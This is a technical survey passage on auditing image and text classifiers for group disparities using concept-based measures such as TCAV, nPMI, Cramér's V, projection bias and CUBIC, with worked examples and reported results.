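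A classifier can be equally sensitive to a concept for two groups and still give them different scores. At a linear layer, the concept direction contributes the sensitivity multiplied by *a* · *c*, the amount of the concept in the image, to a class score. If the sensitivity is 2 and the average amount of "eyeglasses" is 3 for men doctors and 1 for women doctors, this direction alone makes the women's scores 4 points lower on average. This difference is the sensitivity multiplied by the association gap, so the gap has no effect through this direction when the sensitivity is zero.

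When a network has a separate score for each class, a concept can raise one class's score while pushing the decision towards another. If one unit of "eyeglasses" raises the "doctor" score by 1 and the "nurse" score by 3, TCAV gives a positive influence on "doctor", although glasses push the decision towards "nurse". With two classes, it is safer to measure the sensitivity of the difference between the scores.

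Moving to an earlier layer makes a gap between groups possible in principle, but may not produce one. Aslam and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise blond hair in CelebA and tested the concept "necktie" for the class "not blond". With concept vectors based on differences between averages, the TCAV score was 1.000 in all five layers they list, including what appears to be the block that ESCAPE uses. If every image in a class has a positive sensitivity, women and men in that class both score 1, so there is no gap between them. The sizes of the sensitivities could still differ between the groups at the earlier layers, which is another reason to report those sizes.

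On other data, the layers differ more. Aslam and colleagues measure the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the agreement with the pooling layer was 1.000 for the last block, 0.662 for the block before it and 0.244 for the block three before that. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compared eight late layers of a ResNet50 on 96 combinations of concept and class. It used a consistency score that measures how far significant TCAV scores agree on the direction of the effect. The score was below 0.5 for 13 of the combinations. An auditor should therefore choose the layers before seeing the results and report all of them.

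### The caption test

A sensitivity measure is hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a network uses. Kim and colleagues built a test case in which they could find out approximately. They wrote a caption in each of a set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the data, every caption named the right class. In others, random words such as "rabbit" replaced a set share of the captions, for example 30%. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions.

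Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To see which, the researchers tested the networks on images without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had learned to use the picture. They then computed TCAV scores for an "image" concept, built from pictures of the class, and a "caption" concept, built from images with every pixel outside the caption shuffled.

The two measures agreed well. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the image concept were both high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for a prediction. Participants identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

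The version without wrong captions is directly relevant to disparity. Every picture of a cab had the word "cab" in it and every picture of a cucumber had the word "cucumber", so the captions were perfectly correlated with both classes. The network still used the picture more than the caption for cabs, so the strength of a correlation in the training data did not determine what the network relied on.

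The experiment supports using TCAV to tell which of two very different concepts matters more. It gives weaker support for using it in a fairness audit, where the concepts are subtler and the aim is to measure a difference between groups. The ground truth is also incomplete, because a network that does well without captions may still use them when they are present.

### Gender and race in two public networks

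Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to the widely used image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results matched common sense. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. The association between "female" and the class "apron" also comes from these tests. TCAV confirmed an earlier observation that the class "ping-pong ball" was associated with people of a particular race. None of these concepts was a class label in either network.

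These findings are about sensitivity, so they show more than a difference in association scores would. Moving an image's activations towards "female" tends to raise the score for "apron", so this direction affects the output. The findings don't show that the networks miss aprons more often when men wear them. They are also relative, because the researchers trained many of these vectors to separate a concept from related ones. Without this, similar concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to have similar vectors. A high score for one race is therefore relative to the other races on the list.

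Kim and colleagues observed that the signal for race grew stronger towards the final layer, and they interpreted scores from late layers as reflecting a more direct influence on the prediction. The result by Aslam and colleagues is a reason for some caution. Each run gives exactly 0 or 1 at a layer with a linear output, so a small but consistent effect can produce a score of 1 there, which may explain part of the apparent growth.

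### Disparity plotted against influence on errors

ESCAPE's plot combines the two kinds of evidence. The horizontal axis shows a concept's disparity, and the vertical axis shows its influence on the classifier's mistakes. Ahn and colleagues measure this influence with TCAV's directional derivatives, computed over misclassified images. Each concept appears as two circles, one above the other. With dogs as the positive class, the upper circle represents cats mistaken for dogs and the lower one represents dogs mistaken for cats. (The description of the plot is inconsistent about which mistakes appear in which half, but most of it fits this reading.) A circle's distance from the centre line shows the strength of the influence, and its size shows the number of mistakes.

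Ahn and colleagues don't name the quadrants, but their meaning follows from the axes:

| | Concept leans towards cats (left) | Concept leans towards dogs (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on cats mistaken for dogs (top) | The concept is typical of cats, yet it contributes to cats being taken for dogs | The concept is typical of dogs and misleads the classifier when it appears with a cat |
| Influence on dogs mistaken for cats (bottom) | The concept is typical of cats and misleads the classifier when it appears with a dog | The concept is typical of dogs, yet it contributes to dogs being taken for cats |

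The top right and bottom left quadrants fit the usual pattern of a spurious correlation. One of the two experts who tried the tool noticed that concepts leaning towards dogs, such as "grass", tended to influence misclassified cats, while "black", which leaned furthest towards cats, showed the reverse. In the other two quadrants, the association and the influence are in different directions. A concept far to one side with both circles near the centre line resembles classifier A, and a concept near the middle with a circle far from the line resembles classifier B.

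The concept "cage" shows why the second axis is useful. Despite its planted link to cats, it influenced both kinds of mistakes about equally. The disparity alone would have suggested that it mattered mainly for dogs mistaken for cats. The images that matched "cage" best contained tiles, leashes, walls and rugs with stripes or grids, and the leashes were noticeable in the pictures of dogs.

In an audit of a female/male classifier, the corresponding pattern would be that "eyeglasses" is associated more with men and strongly influences the predictions for women mistaken for men. That is better evidence of a problem than the association alone. But the vertical axis covers only mistakes, so it can't show whether the classifier relies on a concept in thousands of correct predictions. Ahn and colleagues also compute only one vector per concept, so they lack the repeated runs that TCAV's significance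 test requires.

### Comparing reliance between groups

None of these experiments compares how much a classifier relies on a concept for different groups. The closest worked example is for text, in *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), where Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues call a classifier unfair if it ignores or overuses a feature for some groups compared with others. They tested whether a classifier of toxic online comments uses sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) in the same way regardless of which group a comment mentions.

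They built their concepts from short sentences, filling the template "They are ..." with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. For each concept they made 100 vectors, each the average activation of 50 of its sentences drawn at random. The audit set was 1,000 random tweets. For the label "toxicity", the average TCAV score was 0.87 for very negative sentiment, 0.47 for negative sentiment and 0 for the other three levels, as one would hope.

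They then replaced "they" with the names of groups. The average TCAV scores for "toxicity" were:

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
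| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving a tweet towards "Black people are wonderful" nearly always raised its toxicity score, while moving it towards negative statements about disabled people almost never did. The classifier's developer had already applied the usual corrections for unequal outcomes, training it to reduce bias against comments that mention such groups, but this difference remained.

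This design varies the group through the concept vector and keeps the audit set the same. The tweets need no group labels, and a gap is possible even at a layer with a linear output, because each group's vector has its own dot product with the weights. However, each vector mixes the group's name with the sentiment. The scores for "Black people" are high in every column, which suggests that the classifier reacts to the name. Nejadgholi and colleagues interpret the scores this way too, but it remains unclear how much sentiment still matters when the name is present. An auditor could separate the two by subtracting the sensitivity to "Black people are wonderful" from the sensitivity to "Black people are terrible" for each tweet, since the name contributes to both. The shares of positive values aren't enough to measure this effect, because a row that runs from 1.00 to 0.92 can occur whether the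 sensitivities differ greatly in size or only slightly.

A concept can also affect a classifier's predictions despite a low score. When Nejadgholi and colleagues mixed very negative and very positive sentences into one concept, its TCAV score for "toxicity" was only 0.01 because the opposing examples largely cancelled out in the average vector. Adding these sentences to tweets still raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.11 on average. Negative sentences had a much higher TCAV score, 0.47, but raised the probability by only slightly more, 0.12. The same could happen with a visual concept such as "uniform" if its example pictures are too varied.

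An auditor of an image classifier could copy the design by building one vector for "eyeglasses" from pictures of women and another from pictures of men, then comparing how sensitive "doctor" is to each. Nejadgholi and colleagues used templates to change only the group, but photographs of women and men with glasses also differ in clothing, hair and background. Subtracting the average activation of similar pictures without glasses, separately for each group, would remove some of these differences. Alternatively, the auditor could use a single "eyeglasses" vector and divide the audit set into women doctors and men doctors, which requires group labels and a layer followed by nonlinear steps.

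## Other ways to measure the disparity

ESCAPE's score is a sum of rank-based values, so it depends on class sizes and on the other concepts in the list. The alternatives avoid one or both problems. Some use a network's internal representations, as ESCAPE does, while others need only a classifier's predicted labels.

### The mean gap and the effect size

The simplest alternative drops the ranks and compares average association scores, as the study of occupations and faces did:

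gap = (mean score in A) − (mean score in B)

The auditor needs the network's activations, a concept vector and a class or group label for every image.

A gap in cosines is hard to judge on its own. A gap of 0.10 is large if scores within each group typically vary by 0.05, and small if they vary by 0.50. The standardised effect size, or Cohen's *d*, therefore divides the gap by the standard deviation *s* of the scores within the groups:

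*d* = gap / *s*

Suppose pictures of male doctors have a mean cosine similarity of 0.30 with "stethoscope", pictures of female doctors have a mean of 0.20, and the standard deviation is 0.20 in both groups. Then *d* is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random picture of a male doctor scores higher than a random picture of a female doctor 64% of the time.

The effect size doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance, because that also depends on the number of images. With *n* images in each group, the usual test statistic is

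*t* = gap / (*s* × √(2/*n*)) = *d* × √(*n*/2)

With 20 images per group, *t* is about 1.6, and a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one audit in eight if the groups did not differ. With 200 images per group, *t* is 5.0, and the chance falls below one in a million. An auditor should report both the effect size and *t*, since a tiny effect can produce a large *t* in a big audit set.

The size of the smaller group limits how precisely the effect can be measured. In the CelebA test set, the effect size *d* between blond men and blond women has to reach about 0.15 before *t* reaches 2, and adding more women would hardly lower that threshold. The effect size also depends on how varied the pictures are. The same gap of 0.10 gives a *d* of 1.0 for uniform studio portraits with a standard deviation of 0.10, but only 0.25 for everyday photographs with a standard deviation of 0.40.

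Like ESCAPE's score, the mean gap does not use the classifier's output. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes a standardised measure that does. The study fits a regression on 969 images to predict each classifier's melanoma score from seven concept scores and three average colour values. A concept's coefficient is the change in the melanoma score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that concept, with the other predictors held constant.

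An auditor could multiply such a coefficient by the gap, measured in the same standard deviations, to estimate how much the concept contributes to the difference in average class scores. This is similar to the calculation with sensitivity at a linear layer. However, a concept can get a large coefficient merely because it tends to appear with the cue the classifier actually uses.

### Mutual information between predicted labels

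Some classifiers assign many labels to each picture, such as "woman", "apron" and "kitchen". *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) measures bias from how often these labels occur together. It takes the difference between a label's association with "woman" and its association with "man". This requires no access to the network's internals and no true labels. It also requires no group annotations if the classifier itself predicts "woman" and "man".

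They recommend an association measure called normalised pointwise mutual information, or nPMI:

nPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[ *P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*)) ] / −ln *P*(*x*, *y*)

The numerator, which is the plain pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often two labels occur together with how often they would do so by chance. It is 0 if they are independent. Dividing by −ln *P*(*x*, *y*) limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. (Aka and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse every value.)

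Suppose half the images show women and half show men. The classifier predicts "apron" on 10% of all images; 8% of all images show a woman and have this label, and 2% show a man and have it. If the label were independent of gender, each combination would occur in 5% of images. For women, the nPMI is ln(0.08/0.05) / −ln 0.08 = 0.19. For men, it is ln(0.02/0.05) / −ln 0.02 = −0.23, so the gap is 0.42.

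The normalisation affects which labels an auditor sees at the top of a ranking. The table adds a label that is a hundred times rarer but has the same four-to-one ratio of women to men:

| Label | Share of images | Difference in rates | PMI gap | nPMI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apron | 10% | 0.12 | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| Bonnet | 0.1% | 0.0012 | 1.39 | 0.17 |

The difference in rates, *P*(*y* | woman) − *P*(*y* | man), is nearly zero for the rare label. The PMI gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, so it is the same for both labels. The nPMI gap is smaller for the rare label but still noticeable.

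Aka and colleagues found the same pattern in Open Images, whose label set has nearly 20,000 entries. They ranked the labels by each measure and counted how many images carried each of the top 100:

| Measure | Rarest label in the top 100 | Most common label in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 6,104 images | 785,045 images |
| PMI gap | 15 images | 10,551 images |
| nPMI gap | 34 images | 270,748 images |

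The difference in rates tended to rank common labels, such as "happiness" and "fashion", as the most skewed towards women. The PMI gap tended to rank rare labels highly, such as "treggings", which occurred on 126 images. The nPMI gap ranked both common and rare labels highly, including "long hair", with 56,832 images, and "Dido flip", a hairstyle with 140.

Rare labels rank high on PMI partly because of noise. If a label occurs on nine pictures of women and one of a man, the PMI gap is ln 9 = 2.2, but one more picture of a man with that label would reduce it to ln 4.5 = 1.5. The nPMI gap reduces the effect of this noise but doesn't measure it. For differences in rates, Ferrara describes a test that uses a normal approximation for large groups and Bayesian simulation for small ones, so a group with few images gets a wide interval instead of a false alarm.

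The experiment shows that nPMI covers both common and rare labels, but not that it ranks biases more accurately, since testing that would require a known correct ranking. The measure also can't distinguish a classifier's errors from real patterns in the pictures. If women wore most of the aprons, a perfect classifier would produce the same gap. If the classifier predicts "woman" partly because it detects an apron, using its own predictions as the gender labels inflates the gap.

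### SkewSize and the pattern of mistakes

Two groups can have the same error rate and still receive different wrong labels. Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes*, measure such differences with SkewSize. For each true class, they make a table with one row per group and one column per predicted class. They then compute Cramér's V, a standard effect size for tables of counts:

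χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

V = √( χ² / (*N* × *m*) )

Here *N* is the number of images and *m* is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The expected counts are those that would occur if predictions did not depend on the group. *V* is 0 if the groups receive the same mix of predictions, and 1 if the association between group and prediction is perfect.

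Suppose a classifier recognises 80 of 100 women doctors and 80 of 100 men doctors. It labels the other 20 women "nurse" and the other 20 men "surgeon". If the mistakes did not depend on gender, each group would have 10 pictures labelled "nurse" and 10 labelled "surgeon". The four actual counts each differ from this by 10, so χ² is 4 × 10²/10 = 40 and V is √(40/200) = 0.45. The accuracy gap for doctors is zero. Equalized odds would detect the difference, but in the results for "nurse" and "surgeon" instead of "doctor".

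To check that V identifies the affected class, Albuquerque and colleagues trained networks to recognise three simple shapes in red, green or blue. They removed all green examples of one shape from the training data, then tested the networks on every combination of shape and colour. Whichever shape they chose, V was about 0.70 for that shape and at most 0.03 for the others. V for the affected shape was 0.25 when they left 5,000 green examples of it in the training data, and 0.49 when they left 2,000.

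They also asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to name the occupations of people in computer-generated pictures. For writers, the accuracy gap was only 0.006, but V was 0.26. For philosophers, the gap was 0.35 and V was 0.93. The generated pictures may follow stereotypes, as the researchers acknowledge, so these values may partly reflect differences in how the pictures show women and men with the same occupation.

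SkewSize compares whole models by reducing the V values of all classes to one number, their skewness. The skewness is high if most classes have low values and a few have much higher ones, so a higher SkewSize is supposed to indicate less bias. But skewness doesn't depend on the overall level of the values, so a model with V values of 0, 0, 0 and 0.3 in four classes gets the same SkewSize, 1.15, as a model with values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The published code also drops any class in which the model makes no mistakes instead of counting it as 0. An auditor should therefore report the V values themselves.

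Computing V requires true labels, group labels and predictions, but no access to the network's internals. V can be high by chance if the predictions are spread over many classes. With 100 images per group and 20 predicted classes, a classifier that treats both groups alike has an expected χ² of about 19, which gives a V of about 0.31. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest removing columns with expected counts below 5, but this would remove none here if each class were predicted ten times in total. Shuffling the group labels and recomputing V many times would show how large it gets by chance.

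V is calculated without using any concepts, so it can't show why a classifier mislabels women doctors as nurses. If every image has a label for a concept, an auditor can use the concept in place of the group. Albuquerque and colleagues did this with 23 kinds of background. A network recognised socks about equally often in pictures of socks on a road and pictures of blue socks, but its mistakes differed between the two sets in a way that suggested it associated roads with running shoes.

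### Projection bias

David, Liu and Fong (2020), in *Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization*, compare vectors instead of images. They train one concept vector for each class and one for each of two groups. Subtracting the vector for one group from the vector for the other gives a direction *ν* that points from one group to the other. The projection bias of a class with vector *β* is the cosine between the two:

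projection bias = (*β* · *ν*) / (length of *β* × length of *ν*)

Suppose the vector for "women" is (2, 1) and the vector for "men" is (−2, 1), so *ν* is (4, 0). A class "nurse" with vector (4, 3) has a projection bias of 16/20 = 0.8, a class "pilot" with vector (−4, 3) has a bias of −0.8, and a class with vector (0, 5) has a bias of 0. The measure requires access to activations and example pictures for every class and both groups, but the class pictures don't need group labels.

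In one test, David and colleagues pasted either a truck or a zebra into photographs of places, using the two objects as stand-ins for two groups. When they varied the share of trucks in a single class, that class's projection bias rose almost linearly with the share. When they gave more classes the same excess of trucks, the projection bias of each one shrank. It was close to zero when all ten classes had the excess, because trucks no longer distinguished one class from another. The measure can therefore miss a correlation common to every class.

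Their training method, Meta Orthogonalization, pushes class vectors towards a right angle with *ν*. They tested it on COCO photographs of people, with 79 kinds of object as classes and gender as the group. The opportunity discrepancy in the table is the absolute difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognises an object that is present:

| Measure, averaged over objects | Standard training | Meta Orthogonalization |
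|---|---|---|
| Projection bias | −0.409 | 0.000 |
| Opportunity discrepancy | 0.131 | 0.125 |

The projection bias disappeared, but the drop in the opportunity discrepancy was well within its standard error of about 0.02. In the truck and zebra tests, a different training method greatly reduced the opportunity discrepancy but left the projection bias almost unchanged. A low projection bias is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for similar recognition rates.

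With standard training on COCO, nearly every object leaned towards the same gender by about the same amount. The projection bias averaged −0.409, with a standard deviation of only 0.024 between objects. If the measure reflected stereotypes, kitchenware and sports equipment would probably lean in different directions. The common lean may instead come from how the researchers trained the vectors. After Meta Orthogonalization, the standard deviation was 0.042, so the method removed the common lean but not the differences between objects.

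David and colleagues also replace the class vector in the formula with the gradient of the class score to measure sensitivity. On COCO with standard training, the average sensitivity was only 0.017, even though the vectors showed a strong association. Opposite values for different objects may have cancelled out in this average.

### The CUBIC score

*CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025) scores a concept without using images or labels. The method applies to two-class classifiers that consist of a single linear layer on top of CLIP. The boundary between the classes is flat, and its normal vector *n*, which has length 1, points straight from class 0 to class 1.

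To represent a concept, they use the part of CLIP that processes text. They encode a word that applies to every picture, such as "person", and then the same word with the concept added, such as "person, eyeglasses". The difference between the two is the shift caused by the concept. The CUBIC score is the cosine between this shift and the normal vector:

CUBIC score = (*n* · shift) / (length of shift)

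A positive score means that adding the concept moves "person" towards class 1. Because the classifier is linear, the score is closely related to TCAV's sensitivity score and measures the classifier's use of the concept more directly than an association score does. It relies on the assumption that adding a word to a phrase has a similar effect in CLIP's space to adding the object it names to a picture.

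Méndez and colleagues checked the score against a measure of bias based on error rates. For a concept *C*, it is

Δ = 100 × [ (TPR with *C* − TPR without *C*) − (TNR with *C* − TNR without *C*) ] / 2

TPR is the share of class 1 images that the classifier labels correctly, and TNR is the same share for class 0. Suppose class 1 is "wearing a hat" and the concept is "blond hair". The classifier correctly labels 95% of blond people with hats and 75% of other people with hats, but 80% of hatless blond people and 90% of other hatless people. Blond hair makes the classifier more likely to predict "hat", and Δ is 100 × (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 15.

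They then trained classifiers on subsets of Waterbirds, controlling how closely a water background was tied to either class. The table lists six of these classifiers. A moderate link means that 40 images break the pattern for every 100 that follow it.

| Link between water and a class | Δ | CUBIC score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with class 1 | 74.1 | 0.133 |
| Moderate, with class 1 | 20.6 | 0.084 |
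| None | 2.1 | 0.045 |
| None | 2.7 | 0.033 |
| Moderate, with class 0 | −11.4 | −0.002 |
| Perfect, with class 0 | −72.3 | −0.084 |

Across all the Waterbirds classifiers, the rank correlation between Δ and the CUBIC score was 0.99, where 1 means that both give the same ranking. On CelebA, with more than 4,000 datasets covering many pairs of class and concept, the correlation exceeded 0.95 in almost 80% of cases.

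These results strongly support using the score to decide which of two classifiers relies more on a given concept, but they don't establish what a single score means. In the table, a classifier with no planted link scores 0.045, while one with a moderate link scores almost exactly 0. Scores between 0.127 and 0.133 correspond to Δ values from 43 to 74. Méndez and colleagues say that estimating Δ from the score is an open problem.

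CUBIC did less well when it ranked many concepts for one classifier, which is the task in most audits. Given a list of candidate concepts for CelebA, it ranked the most biasing one first in 31% of cases and among the top five in 73%. When it searched about 160,000 phrases extracted from image captions, these figures fell to 21% and 37%, so an auditor who examined only the top five phrases would usually miss the strongest bias. The rival methods in the comparison did worse on CelebA.

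The score is a single number for the whole classifier, so it can't show whether a concept matters more for women than for men. Replacing "person" with "woman" and then with "man" might reveal a difference, because the same added word can shift the two phrases differently. Méndez and colleagues did not test this.

### Telling groups apart from explanations

The measures so far compare one concept or label at a time. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, test all of a model's input features together. They use tables of data, where a feature might be education or hours worked. For each person, they compute Shapley values, which split the difference between that person's prediction and the average prediction into one contribution per feature. They then train a second classifier, the inspector, to guess a person's group from these contributions alone.

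If contributions do not depend on the group, any inspector's AUC on new data is 0.5, the value for guessing. Mougan and colleagues recommend checking for a difference from 0.5 with the Brunner–Munzel test, which doesn't require the inspector's scores to have the same distribution shape in both groups. The inspector method requires group labels and enough access to the model to compute contributions, but no true outcomes.

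By one definition, a model achieves equal treatment if the concepts' contributions to its prediction are independent of the group. Since the contributions add up to the prediction apart from a constant, equal treatment implies that both groups have the same distribution of predictions. The reverse is not true. Suppose "eyeglasses" contributes +2 for men and −2 for women, and "smiling" contributes −2 for men and +2 for women. The total is 0 for everyone, so comparing predictions reveals no disparity, but an inspector can identify the group perfectly from the contributions.

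Mougan and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial records to compare inspectors. Each record had three features, one of them correlated with group membership. In one version, the outcome did not depend on this feature, so it did not help the model predict the outcome. An inspector trained on the features could still tell the groups apart, while one trained on the contributions scored near 0.5. Comparing concept scores is like inspecting the features, because it also detects differences that the classifier ignores.

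They also applied the test to a model that predicts income from US census data. For pairs of racial groups, inspectors trained on contributions had higher AUCs than inspectors trained on predictions, as expected, since the contributions contain all the information in the prediction and more. More usefully, the inspector's weights pointed to education as a main source of the difference and hours worked as a smaller one.

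Ferrara writes that an inspector with better than chance accuracy "proves that the model is treating groups differently". This is true only in a broad sense, because the test can detect a group difference in a feature the model uses even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. In a linear model, for example, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by how far the person's value is from the average. If men have more years of education on average and the weight isn't zero, the contributions differ between the groups even though the formula is the same. The test also doesn't establish whether that difference is unfair.

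An AUC of 0.5 isn't conclusive either. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as the inspector, which fits a weighted sum of contributions to be higher in one group. If a contribution has the same average in both groups but varies more among women, this inspector can miss the difference. A more flexible inspector could detect it but would need more data.

Mougan and colleagues tested the method only on tabular data, so an auditor of an image classifier would have to choose what takes the place of the features. One option is each concept's contribution, which at a layer with a linear output is the sensitivity multiplied by the amount of the concept in the image. However, concept vectors often overlap. If the vectors for "eyeglasses" and "grey hair" point in similar directions, both contributions count part of the same effect, and the contributions no longer add up to the prediction.

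### Why signed gaps cancel

An auditor who averages signed gaps across many concepts or classes to get a single number can miss large differences, because positive and negative gaps cancel. In the earlier example, the projection bias is 0.8 for "nurse" and −0.8 for "pilot", so the average is 0.

For some measures, the cancellation is exact for any classifier. If each image gets exactly one class, the shares of women assigned to the classes add up to 1, and so do the shares of men, so the differences in rates add up to 0. For example, a classifier that labels 70% of women and 30% of men "nurse", and everyone else "doctor", has gaps of +0.4 and −0.4. Concept scores that the auditor has standardised within each image, as in ESCAPE's exclusive ranking, also cancel exactly, because they add up to 0 for every image.

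*Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) found this effect in measures of bias amplification, the extent to which a model exaggerates correlations in its training data. The study used gender-balanced versions of COCO, CelebA and a third image collection. The models seemed to amplify bias very little when measured with signed differences, but the average amplification was much higher with absolute differences.

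Absolute values have the opposite weakness, since random errors no longer cancel. With 20 images per group and a standard deviation of 0.20, the average absolute gap between groups with no true difference is about 0.05. An auditor can estimate this baseline by shuffling the group labels, and should compare the measured gap with the baseline instead of with zero.

Absolute values also lose the direction of a gap, so *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) reports both the signed and the absolute gap for models that make predictions about clients. It pairs clients from the two groups and averages the signed difference in their predictions for each combination of incomes. The signed average shows which group the model favours, and its absolute value shows at which incomes the disparity is largest. But because the method takes the absolute value after averaging,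 opposite differences between pairs with the same combination of incomes still cancel out.

### Choosing a measure for each audit design

| Measure | Two classes compared on a concept | Two groups within one class | A group as the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap and effect size | Yes | Yes, with group labels | Yes, by scoring each class on "women" |
| nPMI gap | Yes, if the classifier also predicts the concept as a label | Yes, using only pictures of that class | Yes, the original use |
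| Cramér's V and SkewSize | Only with a concept label for every image | Yes, but without a concept | No |
| Projection bias | Yes, using the direction from one class to the other | Only with separate class vectors for each group | Yes, the original use |
| CUBIC score | Yes, the original use | Untested | Yes, with a concept such as "woman" |
| Explanation-based test | Uninformative, since explanations should differ between classes | Yes, with group labels | No |

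## When the concept vector or the gap cannot be trusted

Scoring images against a concept vector is meaningful only if the vector represents the concept it is named after. A gap in "eyeglasses" scores between women and men means little if a different set of example images would have reversed it, or if beards also affect the scores. Even when the gap is reliable, an auditor learns only about the concepts someone chose to test.

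### Noise from the example images

In Kim and colleagues' method, each new draw of random images gives a new concept vector. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, if the concept images stay the same, the sum of the variances of the vector's entries shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* under mild conditions, where *N* is the number of random images. Using ten times as many random images therefore reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Their experiments with 10 to 300 random examples agreed with this for image, text and tabular models.

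The result leaves out the noise from the concept images. If the vector is the difference between two averages, its variance is

variance = *V*꜀ / *n* + *V*ᵣ / *N*

where *n* is the number of concept images, and *V*꜀ and *V*ᵣ are the variances of a single concept image and a single random image. With *n* = 30 and both variances equal to *V*, going from 30 to 300 random images lowers the total from 0.067*V* to 0.037*V*. No number of random images can lower it below 0.033*V*, so further progress requires more pictures of the concept. ESCAPE's vectors involve no random images, but each one averages only about a dozen segments.

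An image's sensitivity score is a dot product with the vector, so its variance also falls as 1/*N*. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of these scores, so its variance may stop falling as *N* grows. Suppose 60 of 100 pictures of doctors have a clearly positive sensitivity to "eyeglasses", while the true sensitivity of the other 40 is zero. In any single run, those 40 get small positive or negative scores. Because all 40 scores are computed with the same vector, they may change sign together, which makes the TCAV score 1.0 in half of the runs and 0.6 in the other half. More random images bring the 40 scores closer to zero but don't make their signs more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau found this plateau in most of their settings and warn that a score of 0.7 in one run could be 0.5 in another.

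ESCAPE's disparity has a similar weakness because its exclusive ranking keeps only each image's top concept. An image that ranks almost equally for "smiling" and "eyeglasses" can move from one ranking to the other after a tiny change in either concept vector. The mean gap in cosines doesn't have this problem.

### Several runs or one smooth score

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend a single run with as many random images as possible for a stable vector, and splitting the random images among several runs and averaging the scores for a stable TCAV score. Averaging helps because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. In the example, averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation from 0.2 for a single run to 0.06.

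Schnoor and colleagues dispute the splitting. They keep all the images for one vector and replace the hard count of signs with a smooth one, called α-TCAV:

α-TCAV score = average over the class of Φ( *κ* × *S*(*x*) / *τ*(*x*) )

Here *S*(*x*) is the image's sensitivity, *τ*(*x*) is its standard deviation over repeated draws of the example images, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. The constant *κ* controls how sharply the score rises around zero. With *κ* = 1, an image whose sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero contributes 0.98, and one whose sensitivity is a tenth of a standard deviation above zero contributes 0.54. Under their statistical model, this contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

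They object to splitting because each run then has fewer images, which makes its vector noisier and more likely to get the sign wrong. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to a single image, with the same total number of example images in every column. Each cell gives the average score and its standard deviation.

| True sensitivity of the image | One vector, sign only | Five vectors, signs averaged | One vector, smooth score (*κ* = 1) |
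|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.50 ± 0.29 |
| Two standard deviations above zero | 0.98 ± 0.15 | 0.81 ± 0.17 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |

Splitting helps with images that have no real sensitivity, which cause the plateau. But it also pulls real effects towards 0.5, which can distort a comparison between groups. If the true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero for every man and four for every woman, a single vector gives average scores of 0.98 for men and 1.00 for women. Five vectors give 0.81 and 0.96, so the auditor's choice of smaller batches widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.15.

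The smooth score doesn't remove the noise at zero either. Its standard deviation there stays at 0.29 no matter how many images the auditor collects, because the formula divides by *τ*, which shrinks at the same rate as the sensitivity's fluctuations. Setting *κ* to 0.5 lowers the standard deviation to 0.18 and reproduces the five-vector averages of 0.50 and 0.81.

Schnoor and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of birds, using ten attributes and ten classes. The version of α-TCAV that matches the five-run average varied least and standard TCAV varied most, but smoothing hardly changed how the methods ranked the concepts. The choice of method therefore matters mainly for concepts whose influence is close to zero. An auditor can also repeatedly redraw the example images, recompute the gap between groups and report its spread. Some of the noise affects both groups equally and cancels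 out, so it does not add to this spread.

### Permutation tests

A meaningless vector can still produce a stable score. TCAV's usual safeguard is a t-test, but when Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) applied it in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* to pairs that should be unrelated, such as colours with the class "apron" and textures with the class "great white shark", the test showed an effect every time.

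They attribute this to the t-test underestimating how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. Using more runs makes the problem worse. If scores vary by 0.1 between runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs has a *t* of 4.5, which counts as highly significant although the effect is trivial.

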